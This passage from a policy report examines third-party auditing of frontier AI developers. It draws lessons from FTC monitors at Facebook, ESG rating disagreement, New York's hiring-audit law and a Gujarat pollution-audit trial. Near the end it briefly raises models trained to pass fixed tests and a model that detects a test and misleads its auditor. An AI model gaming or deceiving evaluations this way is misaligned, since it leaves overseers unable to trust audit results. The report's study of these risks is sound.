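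But findings without consequences are of little use. A statement in the FTC's *Stryker and Wright Medical; Analysis of Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2020), a merger notice, complained of finding no recent case in which a monitor had identified a serious violation that led to a penalty. The 2023 action came closer, but it sought new restrictions instead of a fine. In November 2024, in the FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing Oral Argument* (2024), Meta was still arguing that only a court could change the order.

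The public learned little from either assessor. Users could read in Protiviti's summary that there were weaknesses, but Facebook and the FTC had blacked out the specific gaps. Swift attributes much of the redaction to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that makes it hard for the FTC to reject a company's view of what is confidential.

In 2018 Facebook commissioned and paid for a civil rights audit that had no outside standard to follow. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it. In their final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions on posts by Donald Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent, but object that the audit had no benchmark for passing or failing and no way to make Facebook act. Facebook said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

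### ESG ratings

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. On a podcast in August 2021, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, suggested them as a model for AI. He argued that governments can't examine every company, and that third-party watchdogs, with shareholders who cared about the results, might work "perhaps even better than regulations".

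Raji and colleagues quote this remark as praise for internal audits, which seems unfair, since Lee was talking about outside watchdogs. Their main objection still holds. ESG covers topics from global warming to executive pay, so it is unclear what a good result means, and certificates can become "cheap talk" that costs a company little and changes nothing. AI already has a version of this problem. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint about Clearview, how it had collected people's photographs.

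*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement among ESG raters, compared the scores that six major raters gave to the same companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relationship. Credit ratings from the largest agencies have a correlation above 0.9. An investor who switched ESG raters could get a quite different list of good companies.

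To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two raters may both score labour practices, but one counts staff turnover and the other counts lawsuits by employees.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One rater may include a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
- Weight accounted for 6%. Raters may agree about a company's emissions and its board but differ on how much each should count.

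Research on ESG ratings has found that raters who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, which suggests that their overall impression of the company influenced the individual scores.

Differences in scope and weight can be legitimate, because investors care about different things. Differences in measurement are more worrying, because the raters were trying to score the same thing. AI evaluators could easily disagree in the same way. For example, one firm might test whether a model helps people make biological weapons by asking it a fixed list of questions, while another has biologists spend a week trying to get around its safeguards. Their conclusions might differ even if both firms were careful and financially independent of the developer.

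Investors are the main customers for ESG ratings, subscribing to firms such as MSCI and Sustainalytics, which rate companies without being hired by them. There are exceptions, such as EcoVadis, which charges the suppliers it rates, and rating groups that also sell services to rated companies. But the auditee-pays model can't be the main cause of the wide disagreement among the big raters. Credit ratings match closely even though bond issuers usually pay for them. Credit raters have an easier question to answer, whether a borrower will repay, and their ratings can eventually be checked against what happens. Even so, credit agencies can agree and still be wrong, as they were about American mortgage bonds before 2008.

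Investors who pay for ratings can also prefer generous scores, for example if they want to sell a fund as green. Greenwashing, or gaining environmental credit through cosmetic steps, can therefore happen even when the polluter doesn't pay the rater. Goodman and Trehu (2022) apply the idea to AI in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, which warns about audit-washing. They consider it "fanciful at this stage" to expect AI audits to work like established financial audits. They want rules to specify who does the audit, what it covers, why it is done and how.

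The EU regulates ESG raters without telling them how to rate. Its ESG ratings regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable since July 2026, requires raters to obtain authorisation from the European securities regulator, ESMA, or come under one of several special regimes. They must explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and may not sell consulting or audits from the same legal entity. Raters can still reach opposite conclusions about the same company, but investors should find it easier to see why. That would help more when raters cover different issues than when one of them measures an issue poorly.

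### Audits of hiring software

Companies that sell hiring software were early buyers of AI audits. In January 2021 HireVue, whose software scores job applicants' recorded interviews, promoted a favourable audit by ORCAA, a consulting company. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career jobs, which was much narrower than HireVue's announcement suggested. Anyone who wanted to read the report on HireVue's website had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to Goodman and Trehu.

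Pymetrics, which screened applicants with short computer games, allowed a deeper examination. It paid Northeastern University just over $100,000, and researchers there inspected its source code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software enforced the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for spotting discrimination. Under this rule, if 50 of every 100 men pass a test, at least 40 of every 100 women should pass too. The researchers did not examine whether the games identify good employees, and a tool that picked applicants at random could also satisfy the rule. Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, which is another reason for caution, but the audit did address a clear question and its findings were made public.

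New York City requires this kind of test by law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the example above, the women's ratio would be 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The calculation is standard, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

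For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover only tools that play a dominant part in a decision, and an employer can decide that its own tool doesn't qualify because a manager has the final say. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published nothing has no covered tool or is ignoring the law.

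The city made little effort to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working with the audit regime. They concluded that vague definitions, including that of an independent auditor, had left auditors, software sellers and employers to decide what the law meant in practice.

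Local Law 144 therefore shows the limits of what a standard can achieve. The city specified the calculations but left employers to decide whether they needed an audit, and rarely checked their decisions. Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid Illinois's law in this way, because it applies to the company as a whole and few of the largest companies could plausibly deny being frontier developers. They could still dispute what their own frameworks require.

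Auditors who take no money from the companies they examine also face difficulties. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies along with work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that only some AI audits led to results such as a product recall, a redesign or a change in policy. Auditors without a contract can choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they often lack access, and companies may retaliate against them.

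## The reply that audit markets can be designed to work, and the evidence on who pays

Defenders of AI auditing accept that auditors failed at Enron, Carillion and Facebook. They reply that people rely every day on private audits of toys, food and medical devices, and that the audited company usually pays for those too. They argue that good rules can make such auditors trustworthy.

A survey of 13 American audit schemes by Raji and colleagues supports the point about payment. Ten use third-party audits. Government agencies run four of these, including nursing home inspections and audits of clinical trials. Private auditors run the other six, which cover telecoms equipment, medical devices, children's products, organic food, company accounts and California's greenhouse gas reports. In all six, the audited company selects and pays the auditor. If the auditee-pays model made an audit worthless,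 safety tests on children's toys would be worthless too.

The survey records how schemes are set up, so it can't show that those toy tests are any good, but it does show which safeguards usually accompany payment by the client. All six private schemes require accreditation, in which an outside body certifies the auditor's competence, and all six give the auditor some access to premises, products or confidential records. Two require auditors to rotate. Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself if the company also decides the scope and the access, and nobody has to act on the result.

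Product testing also offers an answer to the complaint that hardly anyone is qualified to audit AI. Brundage and colleagues point to testing laboratories such as UL, whose safety mark goes on 22 billion products a year. Retailers and insurers want proof that products are safe, regulators can order recalls, and new laboratories keep opening to test new kinds of product. Brundage and colleagues conclude that enough demand eventually produces competent auditors. But testing organisations took decades to develop their methods, and often only a legal requirement made every manufacturer take part.

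### What the defenders would build

Brundage and colleagues offer the fullest plan for such a market in AI. Its main institution is their PCAOB-style oversight body, which they call an "auditor of auditors". This nonprofit would write standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also inspect audits, for example by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, to keep any one government or industry from controlling the body. Raji and colleagues proposed a similar oversight board in 2022.

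Individual auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialisms such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues hope to recruit academics and graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Under the plan, a lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the audited company, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical work as subcontractors. According to the paper, a lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. To address this, the paper suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial audits. The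 exceptions are practical in such a small field, but they allow some of the people with the closest ties to developers to work on audits.

AI evaluators have begun writing their own rules, much as American accountants did before the PCAOB. In December 2025 several organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

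Even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on this year's result, the auditor still wants next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or the whole industry through a levy. They see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Yet some insurers are trying to exclude AI harms from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They recommend no payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They did want progress towards one by the end of 2026, when the companies that signed the White House accord are due to have hired their own auditors.

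### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1995 farmers there sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants. The plants hired and paid the auditors. On paper, the scheme had several of the safeguards now proposed for AI audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

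The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a replacement. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

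- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

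The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the reform did more than attract honest firms.

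About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

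Honest audits changed behaviour mainly among the worst polluters, because the regulator was ready to punish them. The share of readings within the legal limits therefore hardly rose. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

The trial's new rules simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and whether anybody checked the work. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, for example, plants could shop for a lenient one. Raji and colleagues therefore give payment too much credit when they cite the trial as showing that audits are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't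 pay for them.

Some evidence bears on the separate parts. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a recent re-check at one of their plants. The plants still chose and paid these auditors, so the re-check seems to have helped without a change of payer.

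Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. Software began assigning auditors at random, so plants no longer choose their auditors, but according to J-PAL they still pay a fixed cost for each audit. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-checks by 2019. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but kept their old rules. The trial's results may not hold for Gujarat's partial version, since a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor more safely if nobody re-checks the readings.

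### Ratings, car tests and rotation

Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why those differences would grow with the amount of business at stake.

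Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans) more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. The same fees presumably funded both teams, so some distance from the client can help even when the client pays everyone.

Raji and colleagues review similar findings from car emissions tests. Drivers are less likely to return to a station that fails their car. Private stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits.

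Studies mostly suggest that selling a client other services can compromise an auditor's or adviser's work. Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later, so even the hope of a consulting contract may affect an audit. Murphy and Sandino found in 2009 that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they sold the company other services. But another study in the review found that the hope of selling other services made no difference to the quality of independent experts' reports for takeover targets. Bans on consulting therefore have decent support, though the effect does not appear in every setting.

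The evidence on rotation is more mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. A study of financial audits, however, found few benefits from changing the lead partner. Companies did correct their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed errors. But a new partner also knows less about the company, and an auditor could need a long time to understand a frontier developer. In Gujarat, limiting audit firms to three years at one plant did not prevent widespread false reporting.

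One study in the review supports the idea of an auditor of auditors. It compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with others, mostly auditors of foreign companies, that it was not allowed to inspect. Clients paid both groups, but the auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits. This is more persuasive than changes in the PCAOB's own inspection results, because it compares inspected auditors with uninspected ones.

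These findings strongly suggest that a client's power over its auditor is harmful, but they give much less reason to think that changing who pays the auditor would be enough without re-checks and limits on the client's choice of auditor.

### Public or private auditors

A government could avoid the problem of client fees by doing the audits itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine US audit regimes to see when governments do this. They divided an audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

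Public bodies generally did more where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, or the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with few companies, which need fewer audits.

Few companies develop frontier AI, and its risks are very uncertain. Stein and colleagues therefore propose that public bodies or their appointed experts run the critical-risk tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight would audit a developer's governance and security, and run the tests that need only the model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public staff, although Stein and colleagues call this estimate a rough first attempt.

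Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works better when its auditors suit the industry's risks, but they did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of what governments have tended to do than of what they should do.

Aviation also shows that public regulators can have less control than they appear to. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two planes of that model crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from managers.

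Brundage and colleagues conclude that a regulator without its own expertise ends up approving things without real scrutiny. They prefer private auditors with public oversight because governments struggle to match private salaries. They also think spreading the work among private firms makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But the Boeing case could equally support giving the regulator more staff.

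Some of their own figures weaken the claim that governments can't acquire the expertise. In January 2026 they put the UK's AI Security Institute at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Of two leading nonprofit evaluators, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research roughly 15 to 20. The American government's testing centre, however, had far fewer resources than the British one.

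Public testers also miss flaws. Raji and colleagues note that NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring whether it worked worse for some racial groups, and started only after outside researchers exposed the problem.

Both plans would combine private auditors with a public body that watches them. They differ mainly over who should run the most sensitive tests of models.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

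Gujarat had hundreds of plants to audit and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. A firm that lost one client could look for another, and there were plenty of firms to assign at random. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Independence rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, at equal fees, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

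Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for smaller AI companies. The second option seems safer, because a higher limit would not reduce the dependence. A central fund would remove the financial tie, but auditors would still depend on developers for access unless the law guaranteed it.

Unsettled standards are a bigger obstacle to copying Gujarat's approach. The re-checks there worked because the rules set numerical limits, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney a few days apart. AI evaluators use different tests and thresholds, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often don't state what would count as a failure. If two evaluators disagreed, an oversight body might not know whether one had been lenient or had just used a different method.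 ESG ratings have a similar problem. The body could more easily re-check plain facts, such as whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run. Fixed standards would help, but developers could then train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

Another difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. Company accounts describe a year that is over, whereas a developer may change a model while evaluators are still testing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those change. Information security and aviation already have rules of this kind, but nobody has settled how big a change to an AI system should trigger a new audit. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois is better suited to things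 that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, than to the model itself.

Financial audits mainly serve a company's investors and lenders, so they are a poor guide to protecting outsiders with no say over the auditor, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Environmental audits are a closer match. Gujarat's farmers did not appoint the plants' auditors either. But the farmers could go to court, and the regulator could shut a plant down.

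Raji and colleagues propose a national system for people to report harm from AI, partly to help auditors decide where to look. Complaints about American nursing homes predict how they perform at later inspections. However, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad streets, so auditors who relied on complaints alone would miss some harm.

Deliberate deception is hard for auditors to catch in any industry, and Brundage and colleagues concede that audits have a weak record of doing so. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. The first matches best current practice, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. The top two levels are not yet feasible. An employee might disable a safety feature with a small change or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, and an auditor has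 no easy way to prove that the records are complete. For now, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should either state which kinds of deception an audit does not cover or obtain unusually deep access and testing.

Surprise visits can catch simpler kinds of cheating. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, which is one reason the re-checkers arrived unannounced. Patients at English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods. Surprise helps less with AI because a model that detects a test from its contents could mislead the auditor even if everyone at the company was honest.
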